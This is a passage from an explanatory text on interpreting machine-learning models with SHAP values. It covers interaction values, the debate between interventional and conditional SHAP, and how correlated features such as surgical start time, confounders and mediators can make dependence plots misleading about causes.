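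They also compared both methods with human judgment by asking 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache, using four simple rules. One rule added extra points only if the patient had both a fever and a cough. The SHAP values matched the consensus answer in all 12 cases, and the older method did not. This is some evidence that people find Shapley's division natural, but the three symptoms were independent of each other, so the test doesn't show whether this holds for correlated features, where the arguments about SHAP values begin.

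### Blood pressure at different ages

The mortality data come from a survey of Americans examined between 1971 and 1974 and a follow-up study of which of them had died by 1992. Lundberg and colleagues had usable records for 14,407 people, of whom 4,785 had died. The model's output is the logarithm of a relative risk of death, so a contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles a person's predicted risk.

In the dependence plot for systolic blood pressure, the contributions start to climb at about the level where earlier medical research found the risk rising. The dots at high pressures spread out vertically because a high reading raises the predicted risk of a younger person more than that of an older one. A PDP of the same model would show only one average value at 180 mmHg, which would hide this difference between ages.

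To separate the two patterns, Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP interaction values, which also come from game theory. For features i and j, the interaction value is a weighted sum of

v(A ∪ {i, j}) − v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A ∪ {j}) + v(A)

over all sets A of the other features. Each term measures how much more the two features add together than they add separately. The method gives half of the interaction to each feature. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect.

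With no other features, the interaction between start time and complexity has only one term. For an early complex operation it is 210 − 150 − 165 + 129 = 24 minutes, and each feature gets 12. Subtracting this share from the start time's SHAP value gives its main effect, 33 − 12 = 21. For an early simple operation the interaction is 90 − 150 − 75 + 129 = −6, so each feature gets −3, and the main effect of the start time is 18 + 3 = 21. A plot of the main effects has all the early operations at 21 and all the late ones at −39. The difference is 60 minutes, the same as the rise of the PDP. The vertical spread now appears in a separate plot of the interaction values.

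Lundberg and colleagues did the same with blood pressure and age. One plot shows the contribution of blood pressure without its interaction with age, and the other shows only that interaction. For any person, the two heights add up to the height of the original dot. The first plot still includes blood pressure's interactions with the other 77 features.

Interaction values can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in ordinary SHAP values. The mortality model predicts a higher risk for men than for women throughout life, but the interaction between sex and age shows that the gap is widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest heart disease in men as a plausible reason, but the plot cannot test this. In their kidney model, trained on 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients, a high white blood cell count adds more to the predicted risk when blood urea nitrogen is also high. They take this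 as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function. That hypothesis is reasonable to investigate, but the plot alone shows only that the model uses the two measurements in combination.

### What to do about unknown features

The calculation for the early complex operation used a 50 per cent chance that an operation is complex when we know only that it starts early, because half of all operations are complex. But 80 per cent of early operations are complex, so someone who learned only that an operation starts early would expect it to take longer than the calculation implies.

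The two ways of filling in the unknown features are called interventional and conditional. The interventional version, which gave the SHAP values in the table, draws them from all rows:

v(A) = E[f(x_A, X_rest)].

The conditional version draws them only from rows that match what is known:

v(A) = E[f(X) | X_A = x_A].

If the features are independent, the two versions give the same values. The difference is clearest for a model that doesn't use the start time, such as f = 60 + 120C, which is also the true rule for the hospital. This model predicts 120 minutes on average and 180 for an early complex operation.

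In the conditional version, learning that the operation starts early raises the expected prediction from 120 minutes to 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 60 = 156. The start time adds 36 minutes if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, because by then the complexity already determines the prediction. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 18 minutes, and complexity gets the other 42. In the interventional version, an early start leaves the expected prediction at 120, so the start time gets 0 and complexity gets all 60 minutes.

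The conditional value is 18 minutes for every early operation and −18 minutes for every late one, so the dependence plot would show a 36-minute step for a feature that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) regard it as a mistake that the conditional version of SHAP can credit a feature the model never uses. Their example is a model that returns the first of two yes-or-no features, in data where the two always agree. The conditional version divides the credit equally between them.

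Their argument for the interventional version starts from the difference between a property of a real object and the number someone enters into a program. A hospital employee could type "8:00" into the start-time field of any operation's record without changing the operation or anything else in the record. To find out how that field affects the program's output, one should therefore set it and leave the other inputs with their usual distribution. This requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. The only causal assumption is that a program's inputs cause its output, so the result answers the model question.

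Janzing and colleagues also note that Lundberg and Lee's theory used the conditional version, but their software approximated it with the interventional one because the conditional one was hard to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the software by approximating the conditional version more closely. Janzing and colleagues think the theory was wrong and should have used the interventional version from the start.

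Their experiments support the case less than the argument does. They used linear models and took a feature's correct contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. The interventional values came much closer to this in both simulated data and 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor readings. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* notes that the interventional version gives exactly this expression for a linear model, so its values were almost certain to come closer.

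The main objection to the interventional version is that it relies on predictions for combinations of feature values that may never occur, an objection Apley and Zhu also raised against PDPs. Suppose a hospital did all its complex operations early and all its simple ones late. If its model predicted 500 minutes for a late complex operation, that prediction would affect the SHAP values of every operation in the table.

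A second argument concerns indirect influence. A lender might remove a sensitive feature such as ethnicity from a model and still treat ethnic groups differently because other features correlate with ethnicity. The interventional version would give ethnicity a contribution of zero, while the conditional version could give it a nonzero contribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that researchers disagree about this. Adler and colleagues consider it useful to detect such influence, whereas Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output.

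*True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives an example with health records from 25,535 Americans. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index a noticeable contribution, because it is correlated with the features the model used. Including body mass index also made the other features' contributions smaller, even though the model was the same. This is awkward for describing the model, since the answer depends on which unused columns the analyst includes. The paper also acknowledges that there are other ways to find stand-ins for a sensitive feature, such as examining the correlations.

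The same paper tests both versions on two practical tasks. In the first, rejected loan applicants want to know what to change. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by SHAP value and changed up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In a linear model like theirs, the interventional value is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its average, so this result follows largely from the definition.

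The second task was to find genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and generated an artificial drug response from 40 of those genes, so they knew which ones mattered. They then trained a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The interventional version gives no credit to a gene that the lasso has dropped, even if it is one of the 40. The conditional version shares credit among correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40. But correlated genes share this credit whether or not they affect the response, so a high rank does not show that a particular gene has an effect.

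Neither version is easy to compute well. The conditional one requires a second model of how the features are related, and errors in that model carry over to the SHAP values. The interventional one depends on predictions for unusual combinations of feature values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a compromise that sets the inputs as in the interventional version but only uses combinations that resemble the data. Other versions, such as those in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), use assumptions about which features cause which.

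For a plot meant to describe a model, the interventional version seems the better default, because an unused feature ought to have a flat plot. Its vertical spread also has a clear meaning, whereas in the conditional version dots can spread out without any interaction. The model 60 + 120C has no interaction, yet the conditional contribution of complexity is 42 minutes for an early complex operation and 78 for a late one, because the contribution of start time is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

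### Which version the software computes

TreeExplainer's default has changed over time. In the 2019 preprint, it was a third method, which uses Friedman's shortcut for PDPs and follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an unknown feature. Lundberg and colleagues treat the result as an estimate of the conditional version, but it also depends on how the trees are built.

For an early complex operation in the example model f, this method assigns start time a SHAP value of 51 minutes if the tree splits on start time first and 19.5 minutes if it splits on complexity first. The interventional SHAP value is 33 minutes for both trees.

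Lundberg and colleagues describe computing interaction values with this method, so some of the spread in their blood-pressure plot may come from the correlation between blood pressure and age, or from the layout of the trees, as well as from a real interaction in the predictions. ICE curves for people of different ages would help show how much of the spread comes from a real interaction.

By November 2019, Janzing and colleagues had reported that TreeExplainer had changed in line with their argument. It now uses the interventional version by default if the user supplies a reference dataset, according to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022). One edition of the SHAP package's documentation gives the tree-based shortcut as the default when the user supplies no such dataset. The current edition lists the default only as "auto". A different package, shapiq, also has a tool called TreeExplainer,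 which defaults to the tree-based shortcut.

Two analysts could therefore run a "TreeExplainer" with default settings on the same model and get different plots. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper with SHAP values specify the version used. This would be an easy way to prevent the confusion.

### When the dots also show how the prediction would change

The difference in height between dots in a SHAP dependence plot may not match how much the prediction would change if the feature changed, even in the interventional version. In the hospital example, the dots for complex operations rise from −42 for a late start to 33 for an early one, a difference of 75 minutes. But changing a complex operation's start from late to early in the model raises its prediction by 90 minutes, from 120 to 210. The other 15 minutes appear in the plot for complexity, whose contribution rises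 from 33 to 48 at the same time. For simple operations, the dots differ by 45 minutes, but the prediction changes by only 30.

With two features, the difference between the dots is always halfway between the change in that operation's own prediction and the change in the PDP. For complex operations it is (90 + 60) / 2 = 75 minutes. The dots can therefore move in the opposite direction from the prediction. Suppose that in another model an early start adds 60 minutes to the prediction for simple operations and takes 10 minutes off the prediction for complex ones. The PDP rises by 25 minutes, so the contribution of the start time to a complex operation rises by (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 minutes, while the operation's prediction falls by 10.

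*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in a model trained on real data. In its hypothetical example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease and wants to know whether to trust its prediction for a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value of the patient's age is −0.22. In the dependence plot for the whole dataset, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values reach zero at around 53. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were ten years older.

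To test such conclusions, Günther and colleagues examined individual patients together with their 50 nearest neighbours in the data. For one patient, the neighbours' SHAP values for age rose steadily with age, but the model's prediction fell when the researchers changed only that patient's age. They suggest that the contributions of other features changed along with age. For instance, the SHAP value for chest pain during exercise varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among neighbours who all had that symptom, so it must depend on something else about them, possibly their age.

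In a different model, a random forest with trees of unlimited depth, patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values with opposite signs. You can't infer much about similar patients from a single SHAP value in such a model, which is a good reason to plot many values.

The left-to-right reading is correct if the model is additive, meaning a sum of curves with one feature each. The SHAP value of age is then the height of the age curve above its average. Changing a patient's age moves the patient along that curve and leaves every other contribution unchanged, so the age plot shows the whole change in the prediction. Conversely, if each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive, because the prediction is the sum of the SHAP values and a constant. Günther and colleagues illustrate the additive case with a model built from 300 single-split trees, in which the dots for age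 lie exactly on a line and the patient's changing prediction follows it.

Few useful models are additive everywhere, but a model may be nearly additive for patients who resemble each other. Within a group of similar patients, a feature's SHAP value can still vary among those who share the same value of that feature, which appears as vertical spread in the feature's plot. Günther and colleagues prove that if this variance averages at most ε for each of the d features, some additive model matches the original in that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features, the bound is 100ε, so the spread in each plot has to be small to guarantee a close match.

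An explanation card is a short report that gives the doctor this kind of information along with the SHAP values. To make one, the provider of the model does the following:

1. Find the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and note the range of each feature among them.
2. Plot the neighbours' SHAP values against the feature, and fit a curve through the dots.
3. For the patient and each neighbour, change the feature across that range and compute the predictions. These are ICE curves. Shift each one up or down so that it passes through the person's own dot.
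4. Draw the highest and lowest values of the shifted curves as two dotted lines.

The slope of the plot is a fair guide to how predictions change for these patients if the dotted lines stay close to the dots, but if they are far apart, the card carries a warning to the doctor not to use the plot this way. In the hospital example, the shifted curves range from 3 to 48 minutes for an early start and from −57 to −12 minutes for a late one. Both ranges are 45 minutes wide, three times the gap between the dots, so the plot understates the disagreement shown by the envelope.

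In one of the published cards, the model gives the patient a score of 0.565, where any positive score is a prediction of heart disease, and the dotted lines are close enough for an approximate reading. The neighbours here are men between 29 and 62, so "similar patients" can cover a wide range when the dataset is small. In another card, the envelope is so wide that the reader can see the age plot cannot be related to the predictions at all.

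Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies meet the transparency rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, which apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027. They have not yet tested the cards on doctors or anyone else. Two more lines and a paragraph of instructions may not help a reader who already finds a SHAP plot confusing. The cards also describe only the model's predictions. Even with a narrow envelope, a rising age plot means only that the model would return a higher score for a patient with a higher number in the age column.

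## How can start time tell a model that an operation will be long?

Hospital planners often schedule the operations they expect to be long first thing in the morning, so that an overrun doesn't push work into the evening. They may base that expectation on the surgeon's estimate or on a note that the patient's last operation was difficult. The hospital's table may have no column for this information, but it does have one for the start time, so a model can use start time to recover part of what the planners knew.

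The 100 invented operations show how much a model can learn this way. Suppose the table has no complexity column, so the start time is all the model has to work with. Its best prediction for each start time, judged by squared error, is the average duration of the operations that started then, which is 156 minutes for early operations and 84 for late ones. The gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of complex operations, multiplied by the extra length of a complex operation:

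(0.8 − 0.2) × 120 = 72 minutes.

The difference in shares comes from the planners' choices and the 120 minutes from the surgery.

Switching to another type of plot would not help, because the methods differ in how they treat the other features, and this model has none. They all describe the model correctly. The PDP, the ICE curves and the ALE plot each rise by 72 minutes from late to early starts, and the SHAP values are 36 minutes for every early operation and −36 minutes for every late one.

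Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Guessing the overall average of 120 minutes for every operation would be wrong by 60 minutes each time. The start-time model is wrong by 24 minutes for 80 of the operations and by 96 minutes for the other 20, an average of 38.4 minutes. Start time is a good predictor in this hospital as long as the planners keep their habits.

Scott Lundberg gave a similar example in an interview on Podcast.__init__, a Python podcast. Doctors give a certain drug to patients they are worried about. A model trained on the hospital's records learns something about both the drug and the doctor's worry, and the worry is a much stronger signal. The predicted risk therefore goes up when a patient receives the drug, even though the drug lowers risk. In both cases, a column in the table records a decision by someone who had information that the other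 columns lack.

### Start time in models of real operations

Two large studies rank time of day among the strongest predictors of an operation's length. Park, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Predictive Model of Surgical Case Durations Using Machine Learning Approach*, used 161,176 operations at Seoul National University Hospital from 2018 to 2022. They got the best results by training a separate random forest for each of 17 departments. These models were wrong by 16 minutes on average, compared with 71 minutes for the surgeons' estimates. When the researchers ranked the features by SHAP value, the 8 a.m. slot came first, ahead of the patient's ward, the operation codes and the surgeon.

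Park and colleagues suggest that the timing features matter because workflow, staff fatigue and available resources vary over the day and the week. Some of this is plausible. For example, new residents arrive at the start of each month, and the models' largest errors were more common in the first week. But fatigue is a strange explanation for the importance of the 8 a.m. slot, since most staff have presumably just started work.

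Start time may also reflect the surgeons' estimates of duration, which the hospital uses to schedule operations. Park and colleagues do not list these estimates among their models' features. The estimates were often far off, but they still explained 43 per cent of the variation in duration, so a schedule based on them would help predict which operations would be long. The 8 a.m. slot could have given the models some of that information. Park and colleagues make a similar point about the ward, noting that the hospital has separate wards for short and long stays, which would make the ward a proxy for the kind of operation.

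The ranking also depends on how the researchers coded the columns. They gave each of the 14 timing values its own yes-or-no column. To avoid adding 3,061 columns for the operation codes, they numbered the codes and wrote the numbers in binary, which takes only 12 columns. Each binary digit groups hundreds of unrelated procedures. The binary coding splits the credit for the procedure among 12 columns and makes the procedure harder for a model to use, which may have left more for the start time to explain.

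*Machine Learning for the Prediction of Procedural Case Durations* (Kendale, 2023) used 1,177,893 procedures from 13 American hospitals. The chosen model, a set of boosted trees, was wrong by 34 minutes on average, compared with 43 for a simple calculation from each surgeon's past durations. Time of day was among the top three features when ranked by SHAP value and when ranked by the accuracy lost from shuffling a feature's column. The surgeon's average duration for the procedure came first in both rankings.

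The shuffling measure also put the word "free" in the top three. Kendale suggests that "free" matters because it appears in the names of free-flap operations, which tend to be long. On this explanation the word is a proxy, and deleting it from a description would not shorten the operation. But Kendale describes time of day as "resource availability", which sounds like something that could itself speed up or slow down an operation. The study does not test this against the possibility that planners schedule long operations at particular times.

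The difference matters because Kendale proposes that when plans change at short notice, managers could use the explanation of a prediction to estimate how the change will affect the operation's length. In one of Kendale's two examples, the surgeon decides to add a free flap, which changes the operation itself, so a longer prediction makes sense. In the other, an urgent case pushes an operation to a different time of day. If this happened to a complex morning operation in the invented hospital, the start-time model would lower its prediction from 156 minutes to 84. The operation would still take 180 minutes, so the manager would have set aside 96 minutes too few.

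Neither article prints a dependence plot for start time. Park and colleagues rank the top 20 features but do not state whether an 8 a.m. start raises or lowers the prediction. Kendale shows a summary plot with one row of dots per feature. Each dot's position shows its SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for low feature values to red for high ones. This kind of plot can show whether early starts generally go with longer predictions, but it is hard to tell one hour from the next.

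A dependence plot would be more informative because the competing explanations imply different shapes. If planners give the first slot of the day to the longest operation, contributions should be high at eight o'clock and drop sharply afterwards. If tired staff work more slowly, contributions should rise gradually during the day. Neither shape would be conclusive, but the use of the first slot for long operations would not easily explain a gradual rise.

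Schuller, Braun and Hahn (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Optimizing Waiting Times*, are more careful about a similar pattern. They studied more than 8,400 procedures at a German hand surgery centre and noticed that operations tended to be shorter on Fridays. They say they cannot tell whether the surgery was faster or the centre had scheduled shorter operations for that day.

### Testing whether start time is a proxy

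A quick first check for a proxy is to colour the dots in the SHAP dependence plot by procedure or planned duration and see how the colours change from left to right. Analysts looking for interactions check how the colours separate vertically instead. In the invented hospital, all the early dots are at the same height, but 40 of the 50 are complex operations, while 40 of the 50 late dots are simple ones. The colours can come from a column the model doesn't use, so this check works even for a model trained without planned durations.

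The SHAP package offers a related check for columns that are in the table. Lundberg explained on Podcast.__init__ that its bar chart can group features that are largely redundant as predictors. Which of two such features a model uses is often arbitrary. If start time and planned duration appear in the same group, the height of the start-time curve may be a poor guide to how long operations at that hour would last if someone else had planned the day.

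Colours and groups show that two features are related, but not how much of the 72-minute gap the relationship explains. To find out, the analyst can add the planned duration to the table and retrain the model. In the invented hospital, the complexity column serves the same purpose. When the model has both complexity and start time, each new tree removes more error by splitting on complexity than on start time. A boosted model can therefore reproduce every duration without using the start time, and the start-time plot becomes flat.

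Real planning data are less accurate, so the gap may shrink without disappearing. Suppose the hospital records each operation's complexity in advance and gets it wrong for one in ten operations of every kind. A model that uses start time and this recorded complexity averages within four groups.

| Recorded as | Start | Really complex | Really simple | Average duration (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
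| Complex | Early | 36 | 1 | 177 |
| Complex | Late | 9 | 4 | 143 |
| Simple | Early | 4 | 9 | 97 |
| Simple | Late | 1 | 36 | 63 |

Early operations still last about 34 minutes longer than late ones with the same recorded complexity, although the start time has no effect. Late operations recorded as complex are more likely to be misrecorded than early ones, so the start time still helps to identify the complex cases. The drop from 72 to 34 minutes is good evidence that start time is at least partly a proxy. The remaining 34 minutes could be an effect of the time of day, but they could also come entirely from errors in the record, as they do here.

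Training settings can also lead a model to use a proxy. Many programs train each tree on a random subset of the columns, and a tree that has the start time but not the planned duration will probably split on the start time. Checking accuracy is therefore useful alongside the plot. If predictions for new operations are just as good without the start-time column, it adds little to what the other columns already contain.

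Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Spine Surgery Duration*, came close to running this test on 3,376 spine operations at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. Their main model used only information available at scheduling, including the procedure, the surgeon and the surgeon's estimate, and explained 62.2 per cent of the variation in duration. A second model, which also used the time the anaesthetic began, the names of the anaesthetic staff and details of the drugs, explained the same percentage.

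We would expect this if start time is a proxy for information already in the table. But Ko and colleagues do not report a model that included start time but left out the surgeon's estimate, the surgeon and the procedure. Start time may therefore have been of little use for predicting the length of operations at this hospital, even without those columns.

The study also shows that another column can be more useful than planned duration. The surgeons' estimates alone explained only 14 per cent of the variation and were 45 minutes too short on average. Removing them from the model reduced the variation it explained from 62 to 60 per cent, while removing the surgeon's identity reduced it to 54 per cent. Ko and colleagues warn against concluding that the choice of surgeon causes the difference. Surgeons take different kinds of cases and work with different teams, so the surgeon's name may also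 be a proxy.

The most direct check is to compare the recorded durations of early and late operations within a single procedure, which doesn't require a model. In the invented hospital, the gap vanishes within each kind of operation. If a gap remains among, say, knee replacements in a real hospital, it is worth investigating, but start time may still not be the cause. The planners may have scheduled the most difficult knees first, or the surgeons who work in the mornings may be slower.

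Such comparisons often have too few cases. The Seoul data average about 53 operations per operation code, and fewer than four per combination of code and time slot. The comparison is realistic only for common procedures, or for groups of procedures similar enough to treat as one.

The hand surgery centre had better data for this purpose, with about 109 operations for each of its 77 types. Schuller and colleagues did not publish a comparison of Fridays with other days within each type, but their accuracy figures are indirect evidence. A boosted-tree model given only the type of operation had a typical error of 14.9 minutes. Adding both the weekday and the surgeon's level of experience reduced this to 14.1, so the weekday can't have added much once the model had the type. Either the Friday operations were mostly of shorter types, or the Friday difference was small to begin with.

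### Before and after the schedule exists

A proxy can be very useful for prediction. Once the next day's schedule is ready, a manager can use the start times to forecast when each room will be free and how many nurses the recovery area will need. Kendale's main model makes its prediction when the patient enters the room, when the start time is already certain. The reason morning operations are longer doesn't matter for these predictions, as long as the pattern continues.

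The person who draws up the schedule, however, needs the durations to choose the start times. Riahi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving preoperative prediction of surgery duration*, built a model for this stage from 52,171 planned operations at an Australian hospital. They left out the session, the operating room and the operation's place in the order because nobody would know these when using the model, even though including them might have made it more accurate. The final model had only five features, which described the procedures and the patient's health, and was wrong by 20 minutes on average. Ko and colleagues leave the start time out of their main model for the same reason.

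Other columns can have the same problem. At the hand surgery centre, staff assign the official code for the type of operation only after the operation. To use their model in practice, Schuller and colleagues had to replace the code with words from the description written beforehand. A table of past operations does not normally show when each value became available, so an analyst has to ask the people who fill it in.

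In the invented hospital, a planner could not get around the problem by entering different start times into the model and comparing the predictions. The start-time model predicts 156 minutes for any operation in the morning and 84 for the same operation in the afternoon, so moving all 50 early operations to the afternoon would appear to save 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, of surgery. In fact, the 100 operations take 12,000 minutes in any order.

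### When the schedule changes

The start-time model works only while the planners keep putting complex operations first. The table shows how its average error changes if the invented hospital switches policy but keeps using the old model. The operations and the number of early and late slots stay the same.

| Policy | Complex among early operations | Complex among late operations | Average error, start-time model (minutes) | Average error, always guessing 120 (minutes) |
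|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly complex first | 80% | 20% | 38.4 | 60 |
| Random order | 50% | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Mostly simple first | 20% | 80% | 81.6 | 60 |

If the operations are in random order, the model is no better than always guessing the average duration. If simple operations mostly go first, it is considerably worse, because it predicts long durations for the slots that now contain short operations.

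The last policy is realistic. Kendale found that errors were larger for long procedures, and suggests scheduling unpredictable operations after the predictable ones or at the end of a room's list. A hospital that followed this advice would probably move many of its long operations to later in the day. Its old model would then associate later starts with shorter operations, when the reverse was true. The same could happen if a hospital used a model from another hospital with different scheduling habits.

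Changes in medicine can undermine a feature in a similar way. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on the first year of data from their 147,000 hospital procedures and simulated its use over the next three years. To monitor it, they calculated SHAP values for the model's error instead of its prediction, so a negative value meant that a feature was making the predictions more accurate. One feature recorded whether a patient had atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. It reduced the error at first, but its benefit gradually faded, and by the end it was making the predictions worse.

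Lundberg and colleagues traced the change to ablation, a procedure that treats the disorder. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long ablations took, so the same diagnosis no longer implied the same procedure length. A similar chart for start time could show a hospital that its planners had changed their habits. The chart of overall error may not be enough, since it didn't reveal the problem when Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms.

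The usual way of testing a model can hide this kind of decay. Ko and colleagues chose their test operations at random from 2010 to 2020, so the training data included operations from the same years. When they trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, the model explained about 40 per cent of the variation instead of 62. They attribute the drop to changes in the mix of cases and in practice. Riahi and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their model on the final year of their data.

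A model can also change the schedule that its own rule depends on. Suppose the invented hospital replaces its planners with software that uses the start-time model's predictions to put the longest operations first. The model needs a start time to make a prediction, so the software gives each request a provisional slot in order of arrival. The model then predicts 156 minutes for every operation with an early slot and 84 for every other one. The operations with long predictions are already first, so the software leaves them all in order of arrival.

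The final schedule follows the order in which the requests arrived. If that order is unrelated to complexity, early and late operations are equally likely to be complex, and the model's average error rises to 60 minutes. If the hospital retrained the model on these new records, the start-time rule would disappear, because early and late operations would both average 120 minutes.

Leaving the start time out of the scheduling model prevents this circle, but the start time still loses information it used to contain. If software sets the schedule entirely from the procedure and the surgeon, the start time gives a later model no information beyond what is in those two columns. It no longer reflects a planner's decision to give a patient the first slot after reading that the patient's last operation had been difficult.

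From October 2022, staff at the hand surgery centre used a boosted-tree model to help with daily scheduling, but they still combined its forecasts with the schedule by hand. Over the first four months, the median waiting time fell by 31 minutes for inpatients and 24 for outpatients, and the forecasts were about as accurate as in earlier tests. Four months is a short time to detect a feedback effect, and one is less likely when planners can overrule the forecasts. But the centre's start times from October 2022 onwards reflect the model's forecasts as well as the planners' judgment, so a model trained on the newer records could learn a different start-time rule from one trained on the older records.

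## Why can a plot that describes the model correctly be wrong about causes?

A prediction model can use any column that carries information about the outcome, whatever the reason for the connection, but someone who wants to change the outcome needs to know that reason. Causal diagrams show such reasons with arrows, each running from a cause to something it influences. In the invented hospital, arrows run from an operation's complexity to its start time and its duration. Changing a feature affects only what its outgoing arrows lead to. No arrow leaves start time, so moving an operation to another time does not change its length. A model can still use start time to predict duration, because start time carries information about complexity, which affects duration.

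Other causal structures can mislead a reader in other ways. These errors are easiest to see in a simulation, where the researcher has chosen which variables cause which.

### Ten thousand simulated subscribers

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated a company that wants to predict which customers will renew a subscription. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, is one of the group. Their program generates 10,000 customers from written rules. With its coefficients multiplied out, the rule for renewal is

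log-odds = −2.8 + 1.26 need + 0.56 usage + 0.70 economy + 0.35 discount − 0.0175 bugs + 0.035 calls + 0.105 interactions + 0.7 / (0.25 + u/4) + noise.

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of renewal, so adding 0.7 to them roughly doubles the odds. Need is how much the customer needs the product, bugs are the faults the customer has run into, and u is the time since the last upgrade. Advertising and bug reports do not appear in the rule, so neither has any effect on renewal.

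The researchers trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on eight columns: discount, advertising, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. They left out the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer encountered, because a real company would not have measured them. They then drew SHAP dependence plots.

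To find the true effects, they set one feature to a chosen value for every simulated customer, reran the rest of the program and averaged the renewals. They repeated this for up to 20 values per feature and drew the resulting curve over the SHAP dots.

| Feature | SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rises | None |
| Discount | Falls | Small increase |
| Advertising | Rises | None |
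| Sales calls | Rises too little | Larger increase |
| Economy | Rises | Same increase |

Discount, advertising and bug reports are also the model's three most important features by SHAP value, so a manager who worked down the ranking from the top would get the three worst pieces of advice first.

### An unrecorded confounder

In the diagram for discounts, arrows run from need to discount, from need to renewal, and from discount to renewal. The company's sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Half of each discount depends on need and half is random.

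A customer with a need of −1 gets an average discount of about 31 per cent, while one with a need of +1 gets about 19 per cent. The extra 12 points of discount raise the log-odds of renewal by 0.04, but the lower need reduces them by 2.52, more than 60 times as much. The model has no column for need, so it predicts lower renewal for customers with large discounts, who tend to have low need, and the plot slopes downward as the discount increases.

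Bug reports have a similar diagram, except that no arrow runs from reporting to renewal. Customers who use the product more encounter more bugs, and customers who need it more report a larger share of them, about 73 per cent at a need of +1 and 27 per cent at −1. Each bug a customer encounters lowers the odds of renewal by less than 2 per cent. The company can still treat many reports as a good sign when it forecasts revenue, because they come mostly from people who depend on the product. Reading this pattern as causal would suggest adding bugs to increase renewals, and Dillon and colleagues ask the reader to imagine telling the chief of engineering to do so.

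The plot for the economy is right because the program draws this feature at random, independently of everything else about the customer, so no arrow points to it. No other column contains the same information, either. An analyst with real data could check the recorded columns for overlap, but they would need to know the business to judge whether something unrecorded affects both the feature and the outcome.

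High accuracy does not rule out a missing confounder. A simulation in *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, generates the wages of 10,000 people. A college degree adds 2 units to the hourly wage, and ability raises both the wage and the chance of having a degree. A linear model with every column explains 97.5 per cent of the variation in wages and recovers the correct effects. Without the ability column, the model still explains 96.8 per cent, but it exaggerates the effect of a degree. The simulation's rules imply a coefficient of about 3 instead of 2.

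### Redundant features

The plot for advertising is misleading even though the company has recorded everything that influences advertising. In the causal diagram, monthly usage and the last upgrade each have arrows to both advertising and renewal, but there is no arrow from advertising to renewal.

For each customer, the company spends 0.90 to 0.99 times the customer's usage on advertising, plus 2 if the last upgrade was less than one unit of time ago, or plus 1 if it was one to two units ago. Usage runs from 0 to 1, so spending above 2 means a very recent upgrade. Among customers without a recent upgrade, higher spending means heavier usage. Heavier usage and a more recent upgrade both raise the chance of renewal. An upgrade adds 2.8 to the log-odds of renewal on the day it happens, but only about 0.25 ten units later.

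XGBoost is regularised, so its training favours simpler models. The researchers also limited each tree to two levels of splits. One split on advertising separates customers by both usage and upgrade, while using the true causes would take two splits. Using advertising therefore simplifies the model with little or no loss of accuracy, and the SHAP plot correctly shows that the model relies on advertising.

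Dillon and colleagues point out that this mistake is harder to notice than the one about bug reports, because people expect advertising to work. The company might discover the error only after spending the money. The table includes both confounders, so an analyst can correct for them. Double machine learning, a method designed for this, found no evidence that advertising had an effect. It could not correct for the discount's confounder, which is missing from the table, and wrongly estimated that the discount had a large negative effect.

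### A mediator

A mediator is a step on the way from a cause to its effect. In the simulation, sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which make renewal more likely. Calls also increase the customer's need for the product and have a small direct effect on renewal.

According to the rules, each call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through interactions and about 0.126 through need, or roughly 0.27 in total. A manager deciding whether to make another call wants to know the total. But the table has a column for interactions, and a method that holds it fixed leaves out the effect that calls have through interactions. The number of interactions is also nearly the same as the number of calls, so the model can use either column for the information they share. The plot for calls therefore understates their effect.

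When the researchers retrained the model with sales calls as its only feature, the SHAP dots came much closer to the true curve. This worked because the program sets the number of calls at random. Retraining on advertising alone would have made the advertising plot worse, because the model also needs the usage and upgrade columns.

An analyst therefore needs to add confounders and remove mediators, although both may look like redundant columns in the data. The analyst can tell them apart only by knowing which way the causal arrows point. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to keep a column when in doubt, because wrongly including one tends to hide or split an effect, while wrongly omitting one tends to create a false one.

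### Selected cases

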